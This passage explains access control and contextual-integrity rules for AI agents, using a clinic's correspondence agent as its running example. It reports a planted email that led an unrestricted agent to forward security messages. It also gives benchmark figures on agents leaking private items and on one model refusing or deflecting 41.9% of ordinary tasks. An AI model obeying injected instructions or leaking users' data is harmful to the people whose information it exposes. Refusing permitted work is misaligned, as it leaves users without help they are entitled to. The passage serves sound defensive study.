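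A receptionist may tell the agent that Dr Lee wants the results sent. The norm allows the agent to send them if Dr Lee made the request, but authority_ok is false because the message came from the receptionist. The agent could ask Dr Lee to confirm with one click. Treating the receptionist's message as Dr Lee's own request would be quicker, but it would let any receptionist act with a doctor's authority.

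### Proving authority to another system

Inside the clinic, the decision component can look all this up. A hospital portal that receives the results has no access to the clinic's rota, so the agent has to bring proof. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, say the other side should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has the permissions it needs.

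Many agents use their principal's login. South and colleagues describe an agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal as a physician. The portal treats the agent as the physician and gives it access to every patient record. One record includes a specialist's video, which the agent can't process. The agent suggests a diagnosis from the text alone, with a standard caveat that the physician overlooks. If the login had shown what kind of agent was using the portal, the portal could have requested that a person review the video.

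The alternative is a token, a short piece of signed data that a program presents in place of a password. OAuth, the standard that lets a calendar app read someone's calendar without knowing her password, already works this way. A token for an agent can name both parties:

```
subject:  Dr Lee
actor:    the clinic's correspondence agent
scope:    send blood results to the cardiology portal
expires:  17:00 today
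```

The signature lets the portal detect any alteration. The portal can apply both Dr Lee's permissions and the agent's limits, and its log records which of them acted. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities and another 45.6% run them on shared access keys, which don't identify anyone in particular.

A token proves that somebody granted the authority, but not that the agent is using it for the right purpose. As Otsuka and colleagues put it, a credential can verify what an agent is without guaranteeing what it will do. The token is still valid if the clinic's agent attaches the wrong patient's results.

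### Chains of agents

The token becomes less useful when one agent delegates to another. Suppose the clinic's agent asks a laboratory's agent for a report, and that agent asks a courier's agent to collect a sample. The courier's agent has to decide whether Dr Lee's authority still covers the collection after being delegated twice. It has no relationship with the clinic and may not know whose signatures to trust. The laboratory may also describe permissions in different terms from the clinic, so the courier's agent can't easily tell whether the second delegation is narrower than the first. If Dr Lee withdraws the request, somebody has to tell all three organisations.

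According to South, OAuth works well when one organisation controls everything and the user is present, but chains of agents have no clear mechanism for narrowing authority at each step. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that OAuth handles a single delegation well, but that nobody had deployed a standard for verifying longer chains. Until one is deployed, the clinic could forbid onward delegation outside its own systems, though it would then have to do some of the work by hand.

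Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) raise many of these problems in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February 2026 concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how systems should handle delegation, and how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. They also ask how to judge whether a user may see an answer an agent assembled from several sources, which is the difficulty in the average salaries example.

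One candidate they name is Next Generation Access Control, an attribute-based standard with built-in delegation that stores users, objects and policies in a single graph. The comment period ended on 2 April, and the project plans to produce a practice guide with worked implementations. It will start with agents inside companies, where the company controls both the agent and the systems it uses, and leave agents from untrusted outside sources until later. The harder half of the courier's problem is therefore outside its initial scope. That April, Otsuka and colleagues wrote that the concept paper's direction was sound but that it lacked guidance engineers could implement.

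### Signed mandates for payments

Payment companies have gone further, because a shop loses money if it ships goods on a false authorization. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, a user who is present signs a mandate for the exact basket and price. If she will be away, she signs a description in advance, such as two concert tickets for at most £150, and the agent can buy tickets that fit it.

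A signature shows that a person agreed, but a supplier selling to a company also wants to know whether that person may spend the company's money. Blackburn and colleagues designed Provable Authority, a protocol from the software company ChainIT, to check this for each payment. The company keeps a record of who may act, in what role and within what limits. A person whom the record authorizes can give an agent a narrower grant, which specifies the purpose, the permitted payees, the limits per payment and in total, the period, and whether the agent may delegate further.

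When the agent proposes a payment, the system checks the grant and reserves the money. It also computes a digest, a short code derived from the payer, payee, amount, currency and other details, which changes if any material detail changes. The agent then receives a credential that works once, and only for the payment with that digest. If somebody swaps the payee's account number after approval, the credential no longer matches and the payment fails. A new payee or a higher amount falls outside the grant, so a person must approve that exact payment with a biometric check.

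These steps would also catch some human errors, such as a finance director acting on a delegation that the board has since amended. But they all depend on the company's record being correct. If the record lists someone's limit as £50,000 when the board meant £5,000, the system will confirm authority that the board never intended to give. The description of the system also comes from the vendor that designed it, so it is better evidence of what such a system can include than of how well it works.

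### Amazon v. Perplexity

Even a perfect mandate shows only that the user has authorised the agent. It doesn't determine whether the website has to let the agent in, which was the central issue in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity.

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's own computer. According to the National Law Review, when a user asks Comet's assistant to shop, it sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The browser, rather than Perplexity's servers, exchanges data directly with Amazon. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store. But Comet didn't send the short identifying text that would have shown Amazon that an agent was at work.

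Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 a district court issued a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept the assistant off Amazon while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, so it made no difference that the customers had. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a 2016 precedent in which an appeals court decided that Facebook could shut out the company Power Ventures, even though Facebook's users had willingly shared their logins with it.

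The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the injunction on hold before it took effect and overturned it on 4 August. The court's central point, quoted by McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, was that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The law applies to whoever accesses a computer without authorisation, and on the evidence so far, the customer had accessed Amazon with Perplexity's help. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for using an assistant.

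The two courts disagreed about who had entered Amazon's computers. The appeals court limited its decision to the meaning of "access" in the two computer laws and to how Comet worked on the evidence before it. It did not decide that a customer's permission overrides a website's refusal. Perplexity could still lose if new evidence showed that it controlled the assistant closely enough to have entered Amazon's servers itself. The court also left open claims under other laws and noted that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service.

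On 10 September the court refused to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then relied more heavily on its terms. It filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). It had also just begun blocking Meta's assistant Muse and showing users a notice that unauthorised agents violate the terms customers have accepted. On 1 December a judge trimmed the amended lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026).

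Amazon argues that shopping agents should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. Perplexity says that people have a right to choose their own AI. The Indian Express reports that Perplexity also says Amazon objects because agents don't look at its advertising. Both arguments are relevant to the design of tokens. A token that names the agent improves accountability, which is why South recommends replacing agents that pass as their users. But it also lets a website easily block every agent that competes with its business. Developers will have little reason to identify their agents if doing so only gets the agents blocked.

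Amazon's terms create a different risk for people who use agents. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that the conditions on agents apply to Amazon's customers, not to companies like Perplexity. Commenting on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue those customers instead. So a customer who gives an assistant full permission to shop may be the one who breaks the contract.

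An agent's policy needs a separate condition for the website's permission, because the user has no authority to give it. Suppose the cardiology portal bans automated uploads. The clinic's rule permits the message because the patient has consented, Dr Lee has asked, and the results would help the treatment. The agent should still leave the upload to a member of staff.

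## How can a rule depend on context?

A message can satisfy consent_ok and authority_ok and still be wrong to send. Suppose a patient has agreed to let the clinic send her records to her cardiologist for treatment, and Dr Lee asks the agent to send the cardiologist "her whole file". The file includes psychotherapy notes from ten years ago. She has consented and Dr Lee has the authority, but the cardiologist probably has no use for those notes.

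The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains what is wrong with such a message. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its social setting, such as health care, education or friendship. Privacy in this sense differs from secrecy, because patients can tell doctors things they tell nobody else without losing privacy. It also differs from personal control, because some flows are appropriate whatever the person wants, such as a report to a public health authority about a dangerous infection.

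### One flow, five parameters

In *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, Datta, Blocki and colleagues list five parameters of a norm about information: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes). The table starts from an appropriate flow of information, in which a clinic sends a patient's blood results to her cardiologist in confidence. Each row changes only one parameter.

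| Parameter | Appropriate flow | A change that makes it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The clinic | A laboratory technician who recognised her name |
| Recipient | Her cardiologist | Her employer |
| Subject | The patient | Her sister, whom the cardiologist doesn't treat |
| Type of information | Blood results | Psychotherapy notes |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | In return for payment |

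A list of sensitive types of data would catch only the psychotherapy notes, because the other four wrongful flows contain the same type of data as the appropriate one.

Consent is one transmission principle among several, and people expect different principles in different settings. *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues, 2016) points out that a patient tells her doctor about her health in confidence and doesn't expect to hear about the doctor's, whereas friends expect to hear about each other's problems. Norms also change over time. The theory favours established norms by default but accepts a new one if it better serves the purposes of the setting. Someone who writes rules for a clinic therefore has to know the purposes of health care as well as what clinics usually do.

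### Writing the norms in logic

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, turned part of the theory into temporal logic, which can describe past and future events as well as present ones. Their norms are of two kinds. A positive norm allows a message if some condition holds, and a negative norm allows it only if some condition holds. A message is permissible when

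(φ₁⁺ ∨ φ₂⁺ ∨ …) ∧ (φ₁⁻ ∧ φ₂⁻ ∧ …)

A message must satisfy at least one positive norm and every negative norm. The main American law on medical privacy, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), has a positive norm that lets a provider disclose health information for treatment. It also has a negative norm that requires the patient's authorisation for most uses of psychotherapy notes. If a clinic sends such notes to another doctor for treatment without that authorisation, the message satisfies the positive norm but breaks the negative one, so it is unlawful.

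Many norms also depend on what happened earlier or must happen later. Zimmer (2007), in *Economist on Contextual Integrity*, reproduces a plain version of a rule from the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), which covers financial privacy. With shorter names, it is:

send(bank, third party, data) → PREVIOUSLY send(bank, customer, notice) ∨ EVENTUALLY send(bank, customer, notice)

If a bank sends a customer's data to a third party, it must either have sent the customer a notice already or send one afterwards. A program can search a log for an earlier notice. But a run-time check could never block a disclosure under this rule, because the rule sets no deadline for a later notice and the bank could always still send one.

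Barth and colleagues also distinguish weak from strong compliance. An action complies weakly if it meets every requirement that applies now. It complies strongly if it also leaves some way to meet all the duties that fall due later. Suppose the clinic must tell patients within a week whenever it sends their results to someone else, and must not contact a patient for a month after she asks to be left alone. If a patient makes that request and the agent sends her results to a specialist the next day, the message complies weakly because it breaks no rule at that moment. It doesn't comply strongly, because the clinic will have to break one of the two rules within the week. A check for strong compliance would stop the message, but the program has to search possible futures as well as the log. Passing the check shows only that the clinic can still comply, so somebody has to make sure that it does.

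### Two privacy laws, clause by clause

Barth's group tried their logic on nine clauses of the two laws. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, extended it to all the parts that govern the transmission of information. Their specification takes up about 120 pages, including the legal text and explanations. It leaves out abstract demands, such as a duty to develop standards that keep customer records secure.

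| | Positive norms | Negative norms | Exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | 58 | 7 | 19 | 84 |
| GLBA | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The counts reflect the two laws' opposite defaults. HIPAA forbids any disclosure it doesn't list, while GLBA permits any disclosure it doesn't rule out. The clinic's policy uses the same default as HIPAA.

The earlier logic could not represent people changing roles. DeYoung and colleagues added actions for taking up and leaving a role. They also separated holding a role from acting in it, as role-based access control does.

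They represented purposes as labels in a hierarchy, so that giving a blood test falls under treatment. This lets a program compare two purposes, but the law doesn't settle how far a purpose reaches, such as whether a health authority that receives hospital data to control a disease may later use it for something else. A strict limit protects privacy better, but it can also cause trouble. If a doctor sends blood to a laboratory for analysis and forgets to allow its use for billing, the laboratory might not complete the analysis.

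Beliefs were even harder to express in logic. HIPAA lets a hospital alert the police to a death if it suspects a crime. Without that condition, the clause would let hospitals tell the police about every patient who died. The formula therefore contains a predicate for "believes that the death may be the result of a crime", but a person has to say whether it is true because that can't be determined by the logic.

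Writing the formulas also exposed what DeYoung and colleagues consider a loophole in GLBA. A company that receives customer data from a bank may pass it to an unrelated company only if the bank could lawfully have sent it there directly. But this clause covers only companies that received the data from a bank, so it doesn't restrict the next company in the chain. DeYoung and colleagues suggest applying the limit to all data that originated at a bank. If the clinic lets other organisations' agents pass results on, it should likewise attach the limit to the results themselves and not just to the first recipient.

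DeYoung and colleagues estimate that software could enforce 17 of the 84 HIPAA clauses and 8 of the 15 GLBA clauses without a person checking individual disclosures. If trained staff without legal or medical expertise spend a little time on each disclosure, the totals rise to 47 and 12. The other 37 HIPAA clauses need substantial work by experts. These estimates are the researchers' own judgements. Almost every clause requires sorting information into categories, and the estimates predate language models that can do this with free text. A better classifier would help with the sorting, but it couldn't determine what a hospital believed.

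Logical checking is no longer the main obstacle. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) describes a study that checked several million log entries from a distributed computing platform against very large temporal policies. The researchers first had to extract those policies very carefully from engineers' informal descriptions.

### A definition of context_ok

HIPAA's treatment clause becomes a formula with four conditions. The sender acts as an organisation that the law covers, the recipient acts as a health care provider for the subject, the data is health information, and the purpose is treatment by that provider. HIPAA doesn't require the patient's consent for such a disclosure. The clinic's norm does, so consent_ok remains a separate condition, and context_ok can follow the law's pattern:

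```
context_ok(message, now) if
    the agent sends message on behalf of the clinic
    and message.recipient is treating message.patient at time now
        and receives message in that role
    and everything in message.attachment is about message.patient
        and is of a type relevant to that treatment
    and the recipient has a duty to keep it confidential
    and message really serves that treatment
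```

The definition covers all five parameters. The old psychotherapy notes fail because their type isn't relevant to the heart treatment, and a page about the patient's sister fails because its subject isn't the patient. The clinic can check most of the conditions against its records, but a clinician has to decide in advance which types of result are relevant to which treatments.

The last condition, "for treatment", is different because it concerns why somebody wants the information. Suppose the cardiologist also assesses applicants for a life insurance company. On Monday she needs the patient's results to adjust a dose, and on Tuesday she wants them for the patient's insurance application. The agent could send the same attachment to the same address both times, with the words "latest results attached, as discussed", and nobody could tell from the messages which one was for treatment. Adding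 a "purpose: treatment" field wouldn't help, since it records only what somebody declared.

The evidence has to come from outside the message. The agent could look for an open referral or an appointment next week, but these are proxies, like the ones for the care robot's rules. A referral can stay open for a year after treatment ends, and a doctor who calls for an urgent second opinion may not have a referral.

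An organisation can sometimes arrange the work so that the purpose is hardly in doubt. DeYoung and colleagues give the example of a hospital information desk whose staff can see only the patient directory and answer only directory enquiries. The clinic could similarly let the agent send results only to the cardiology department's referral inbox, which nobody uses for insurance work. The address would be good evidence of the purpose, though the cardiologist could still copy a result into an insurance report.

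When the purpose is still uncertain, DeYoung and colleagues recommend allowing the disclosure and auditing it later, because stopping to ask a person could delay a patient's care. Datta and colleagues built a program for such audits. It marks each condition as true, false or unknown, checks as much of the policy as the log allows, and returns the rest for a later check or for a human auditor. Auditing later suits a hospital whose doctors need records in an emergency. The clinic's agent usually has time to ask and can't take back a message, so it could send results when there is an open referral and otherwise ask Dr Lee what the results are for.

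### Rules from developers

The clinic can write context_ok by hand because its agent does one kind of work. A general assistant that manages files, e-mail and door locks needs many more contextual rules, and a person or a program has to produce them.

*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CSAgent, a system in which developers write the rules before release. Each rule is tied to a function of an app and a likely intention of the user, so the conditions for deleting a file depend on what the user is trying to do. If she wants to clear temporary files, the file must be in a temporary folder and old enough. If she names a particular file, it must not be critical to the system. If she wants to remove duplicates, CSAgent must confirm that the file is a duplicate and that a recent backup exists. A language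 model helps to draft the rules from the app's documentation or code, and developers can review them. While the agent works, a model identifies the user's intention, and ordinary code then checks the conditions.

On three sets of agent tasks, CSAgent stopped more than 99.36% of attacks. This is strong evidence that it protects against attacks, but weaker evidence that it would stop a well-meant message to the wrong colleague. It added 6.83% to the agents' response time and reduced their usefulness by 9.33%. The design depends on developers foreseeing what users will want. If the model picks the wrong intention at run time, the code will check the wrong conditions.

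### Rules written for each task

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) generate a new policy for every request instead. Their system, Conseca, gives a language model the user's request and some trusted information, such as the date and the user's contacts and folder names. The model writes a policy for that task, with a reason for each rule, and ordinary code enforces it. Conseca never gives the model the text of incoming e-mails, so an attacker can't use an e-mail to change the policy.

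For example, a user called Alice asks the agent to read her unread work e-mails and answer any urgent ones. The generated policy lets the agent send messages from Alice to addresses at her company if the subject line contains "urgent", and forbids it to delete anything. The policy is sensible, but it would block a reply headed "Re: server down" and allow one headed "Not urgent".

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the system on 20 invented tasks, with five trials of each.

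| Policy | Tasks completed, on average |
|---|---|
| No restrictions | 14.0 of 20 |
| Everything except deletion | 12.2 of 20 |
| Conseca | 12.0 of 20 |
| No changes of any kind | 0 of 20 |

Conseca's evaluation also included a planted e-mail that told the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities to another employee. The unrestricted agent obeyed even when the user had only asked it to sort her mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to do what her urgent e-mails requested. One planted e-mail is a small test, but it shows Conseca allowing an action in one context and blocking it in others.

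Isolating the policy-writing model protects the policy but also limits it. If a user says "carry out the tasks in my manager's email", the model can't read the email, so it can't determine which actions to allow. The policy also depends on how well the model understands the user's preferences and the relevant social norms.

Gong and colleagues also object that generated policies vary. They had a model write policies for the same functions several times, with its randomness set to zero. On a scale where 1 means identical, the policies averaged 0.91 for similarity of structure but only 0.60 for similarity of meaning. Two employees who made the same request could therefore get different permissions, and a corrected error could return. Gong's team also uses a model to draft rules, but every user gets the same reviewed set, so developers can correct an error once for everybody. However, that set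 can't include a rule written for a request that nobody expected.

### Rules from surveys

Shvartzshnaider and colleagues asked people what they find appropriate, whereas developers and language models have to guess. The researchers built questions about education from the five parameters. A question might ask whether it is acceptable for a professor to share a student's grades with a teaching assistant in confidence. The possible combinations of values gave about 28,000 questions, which the researchers cut to 1,411 by removing those that made little sense. They recruited 451 American students and recent graduates, and about 30 people answered each question.

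A program turned each flow with enough "yes" answers into a rule in Datalog, a simple logic language. Respondents approved 315 flows at a threshold of 50% and 115 at a threshold of 66%. In 36 cases the "yes" and "no" answers tied.

The researchers then used a theorem prover to check whether the approved rules allowed anything that respondents had rejected. They found 138 such cases among the 1,096 flows without majority approval. For instance, respondents let professors share a student's test result with a teaching assistant but not with other students. A teaching assistant may also be a student, so the approved rule allowed a rejected flow. All the conflicts disappeared when the researchers assumed that nobody held two roles. DeYoung and colleagues distinguish between holding a role and acting in it, which would probably resolve many of these cases, because the professor is writing to the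 person as an assistant.

Using the 66% threshold, the prover also found 59 cases in which information could travel in steps but not directly. For example, if a student was doing badly, a teaching assistant could report the student's attendance to the professor, and the professor could report it to the head of department, but only 17% of respondents let the assistant report it directly to the head. The researchers treat this as a possible inconsistency, but people may want the extra step because it lets the professor decide whether the matter deserves the head's attention. An agent that combined the two permissions into one automatic message would remove that decision.

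A survey shows what most respondents expect, which may not be what a particular person wants or what the setting ought to allow. It also needs new questions whenever a new kind of recipient appears. A survey of the clinic's patients could help decide which types of result a dermatologist should normally receive, but it couldn't replace any patient's consent.

### What agents do without such rules

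Many agents have no contextual rules and rely on the model's judgement. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 such agents with a benchmark called AgentCIBench. Each of its 117 scenarios describes the contents of a user's apps, such as messages, a calendar and a to-do list, and gives the agent an ordinary request, with no attacker involved. The scenario also lists the items that the agent's message must include and those it must leave out. In some scenarios the private items are next to the relevant ones, in some the request is vague, and in others the content would suit a different recipient.

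On average, agents leaked at least one forbidden item in 67.9% of scenarios, and 12 of the 15 leaked in more than half. The table gives five of them.

| Agent | Included everything required | Leaked | Refused or deflected | Leaked, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% | 54.5% |
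| Kimi K2.6 | 43.6% | 62.4% | 22.2% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at including the information the task needed but the worst at leaving out the rest, so an organisation that chose its agent by task performance alone could have picked the one that leaked the most. GPT-5.4's low overall rate came partly from refusing to act.

Goel and Gurevych started with 28 everyday requests and used a search program to alter them, keeping the versions in which other models completed the task and leaked. Because of this selection, these percentages don't estimate how often agents leak in daily use. They are better evidence of differences between the agents, and they don't cover models released since.

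The agents in the main test received the apps' contents as text. In a further test, two of them operated the apps themselves in 50 scenarios, but they often ran out of steps before producing anything. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 of the 14 runs that produced a message or other output, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. In one run, the user said that Nora had asked for a status update and told the agent to send her the remaining items on the to-do list. The agent followed the request literally and sent all twelve, including errands involving a vet, a plumber and a dry-cleaner. A person who knew Nora as a colleague probably wouldn't have sent her the whole list.

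When Goel and Gurevych told three models to name the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing, leakage excluding refusals fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of messages that included everything required rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. They also tried having a separate model remove private items from finished drafts without knowing the task. This cut overall leakage from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the model deleted so much that only 22.5% of messages still contained the required information. A run-time check on the clinic's messages would have the same problem if it received only the attachment, so the enforcement component should also identify the recipient and patient and state the purpose.

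### Does the theory still work for agents?

An assistant that reads a user's mailbox, calendar and shopping list works in several settings at once. Researchers disagree about whether contextual integrity can still guide it, and Jenkins and colleagues report both positions from a workshop of 30 experts in March 2026. One is that researchers should discard the theory, because it relies on the norms of a setting to assess information flows, and the spaces where agents operate don't have well-defined norms yet. Agents also help shape those spaces, so their behaviour may influence which norms develop. The opposing view is that the basic idea is sound but engineers need to change how they apply it.

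In the formal model in Kafura's lecture slides *Contextual Integrity* (2009), each role belongs to one context. But when an assistant reads a message from a woman's clinic and moves her work meeting to fit the appointment, it acts for her as both a patient and an employee, so it is not obvious which role a rule should treat as active. An agent can also infer things that nobody told it. Jenkins and colleagues describe a pet-care assistant whose delivery schedule reveals when the house is empty. Nobody sent the assistant that fact in a particular setting, so it is unclear which setting's norms should govern the fact.

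Defenders of the theory can point to the message to Nora. The agent had combined information from work and private life, but the message still had one sender, one recipient and a recognisable purpose, and ordinary workplace norms are enough to explain why the vet didn't belong in it. The theory seems to work well for information that leaves an agent, but less well for what the agent combines or infers internally. The clinic can avoid much of this problem by giving its agent access only to the clinic's correspondence. That is harder with a personal assistant, because people want its help with tasks like arranging a work meeting around a medical appointment.

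## What happens when rules have exceptions or conflict?

Suppose one of the clinic's patients collapses and arrives at a hospital unconscious. The doctor treating her needs her latest blood results, and Dr Lee asks the clinic's agent to send them. The request satisfies authority_ok and context_ok, but nobody ever asked the patient for her consent. Because consent_ok is false, the agent holds back the results, even though nearly everyone would want it to send them.

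### Conclusions that new facts can overturn

When rules have exceptions or conflict, people use defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion stands until a stronger reason removes it. For example, "She hasn't consented, so we may not share her results" is a good argument until somebody adds that she is unconscious and may die. In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls it "monotonic" and calls defeasible reasoning "nonmonotonic".

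The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater supports the opposite conclusion, as the emergency does here. An undercutting defeater only removes the evidence's support for the conclusion. If a patient was heavily sedated when she signed a release form, her signature no longer shows that she agreed, but the sedation doesn't show that she refused.

H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1949 that legal reasoning is often defeasible. For example, a claim that a contract exists can fail in exceptional circumstances even if the case fits the standard definition of a contract. A judge also has to decide using only the facts the two parties present. A run-time check relies on incomplete facts too, but it can't account for an exceptional circumstance unless somebody has written a rule for it.

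### An emergency exception

To see the conflict, it helps to write the clinic's default as an explicit prohibition and put the exception beside it:

```
consent rule:    forbid send if not consent_ok

emergency rule:  permit send if not consent_ok and emergency
                     and authority_ok and context_ok
```

The predicate "emergency" is true if the patient can't answer and waiting would endanger her. For the unconscious patient, the consent rule forbids the message and the emergency rule permits it. In classical logic these conclusions contradict each other, and the program could derive any statement from the contradiction. In a cautious defeasible logic, neither conclusion follows. The system then falls back on its default, which at the clinic is to block the message, so adding the emergency rule has changed nothing.

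The clinic also has to state that the emergency rule beats the consent rule. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) uses a logic that encodes laws for robots as a triple (F, R, >), where F is a set of facts, R is a set of rules, and > records priorities such as this one. With "emergency rule > consent rule", the agent sends the results. If the patient wakes up and can answer, "emergency" becomes false and the consent rule blocks further messages until she agrees.

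### Should the exception beat a refusal?

Now suppose the register contains a refusal that the patient signed in March. The predicate consent_ok is false both for a patient who refused and for one whom nobody asked, so the emergency rule would send the results in either case. To treat them differently, the clinic needs another rule:

```
refusal rule:    forbid send if the patient has refused such a message
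```

The emergency rule is easiest to justify by assuming that an unconscious patient would agree to share her results if she could. An earlier refusal undercuts that assumption. If she wrote that nobody outside the clinic may see her results even if her life is at risk, sending them would treat her decision as valid only while she was able to repeat it.

But people rarely think about emergencies when they fill in forms. A patient who barred the hospital from her records after an argument about a bill probably didn't mean to risk her life. The clinic could let the refusal rule take precedence only when the refusal mentions emergencies, and otherwise have the agent alert a clinician at once. The clinician would still face a hard decision, but could read what the patient wrote and perhaps call her family.

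### One conflict, eight methods

Ranking every pair of rules by hand takes a lot of work, so many systems apply a general method for resolving conflicts. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson list four standard ones in the access-control language XACML: permissions override prohibitions, prohibitions override permissions, the first applicable rule wins, or only one policy may apply. Lawyers have long used three others, favoring the more specific rule, the later rule or the rule from the higher authority. A system can also ask a person to decide.

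The outcome for the unconscious patient depends heavily on the method. Suppose the hospital group that owns the clinic issued the consent rule in 2026, the clinic's director issued the emergency rule in 2025, and the policy lists the consent rule first.

| Method | What happens to her results |
|---|---|
| Any prohibition wins | Blocked |
| Any permission wins | Sent |
| First match wins | Blocked, but sent if somebody swaps the two rules |
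| Only one may apply | Error, because both apply |
| More specific wins | Sent, because the emergency rule has the consent rule's condition and more |
| Later wins | Blocked |
| Higher authority wins | Blocked |
| Ask a person | Held until somebody answers |

Preferring the specific rule works well for exceptions because an exception is usually narrower than the rule it limits. It can't settle the conflict between the emergency rule and the refusal rule, because each covers many cases the other doesn't, so neither is more specific. If later rules take priority instead, the group could override an older emergency exception just by reissuing the consent rule to correct a spelling mistake.

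Asking a person works only if the question is good. Termont and colleagues suggest that software could resolve some conflicts by working out the right questions to ask a human. For Dr Lee, "Can the hospital treat her safely without these results?" would be a much better question than "Two rules conflict, proceed?"

### When prohibitions always win

Amazon Web Services developed Cedar, an open-source policy language, and uses it to control AI agents. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe computer-checked proofs that, in their model of the language, "forbid" rules always override "permit" rules and the order of the rules makes no difference. They also compared the model with the production code on millions of random inputs. The proofs exposed four bugs, and random testing,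 including this comparison, exposed 21 more.

This method makes prohibitions easy to understand. Cedar's documentation points out that a reader can interpret a "forbid" rule without knowing which "permit" rules exist or which ones somebody may add later. But it also means that the clinic's emergency rule can never win. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, policies don't refer to one another, so the clinic can't rank the emergency rule above the consent rule. It has to put the exception inside the prohibition:

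```
forbid send when not consent_ok unless emergency
```

This "unless" only lifts the prohibition, so the clinic also needs a "permit" rule for emergencies. The refusal rule can stay as a separate prohibition, which will then always override the emergency exception.

Whoever wants an exception must therefore be able to edit the prohibition. The hospital group might like that, because no clinic could weaken the group's consent rule without asking. It would be less helpful if the group had forgotten to allow for emergencies and took a month to approve changes. NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* explains that the company's Cedar-based permission service lets administrators configure priorities. With priorities, however, a reader can no longer tell from a prohibition alone whether it will take effect.

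### Proposals for ODRL

ODRL, the rights language the clinic could use for consent, has three settings for a conflict: the permission wins, the prohibition wins, or the whole policy becomes invalid. Iype's *Beyond Permit and Prohibit* applies them to a bank that wants to send a customer's data abroad. One rule, derived from the GDPR, forbids transfers to countries without adequate data protection. Another, from a contract, permits transfers if the customer has explicitly consented.

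The GDPR has an exception that can allow the transfer if the customer has consented, but two of the settings block the transfer anyway. The third allows it by letting a contract override a statute, which Iype considers disastrous for a bank. Iype proposes adding XACML's methods to ODRL, along with numerical weights for rules. Each decision would also produce a report of which rule applied, which rules it overrode and by what method.

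Such a report would help anyone who later has to explain an agent's action. The weights are less convincing, because the bank would have to give the contract more weight than the statute to allow the transfer, and the contract would then also override the statute when the customer's consent fell short of what the GDPR requires. The transfer is lawful because the statute contains an exception, so the bank should write the transfer as an exception to the GDPR rule.

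In *ODRL Open Issues*, Rodríguez-Doncel, Fornara and Cimmino gathered more than 30 requirements for a future ODRL 3.0 from publications, bug reports and mailing-list messages. One is a formal way to resolve conflicts that supports the three legal principles. The programme of a July 2026 workshop included both papers and a session on planning a working group (W3C, *Workshop Agenda*, 2026). ODRL users may therefore have to wait some time for a standard solution.

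### What nested exceptions cost

The rules for care robots avoid the need for priorities by nesting exceptions in a fixed order. Troquard and colleagues translate each nested rule into separate lines of ordinary logic. In the curtain rule, let a mean that the user asks the robot to open the curtains, d that the user is dressed, and h that the user is highly distressed:

a ∧ d → open the curtains

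a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → keep them closed and explain why

a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → open the curtains

No two lines can apply at once, so the rule never conflicts with itself. However, each line has to repeat the conditions of the earlier ones. The curtain rule has two exceptions and needs eight conditions. A rule with ten exceptions would need 76, and one with twenty would need 251. A program can write these lines, so their length is mostly a problem for people who have to read them.

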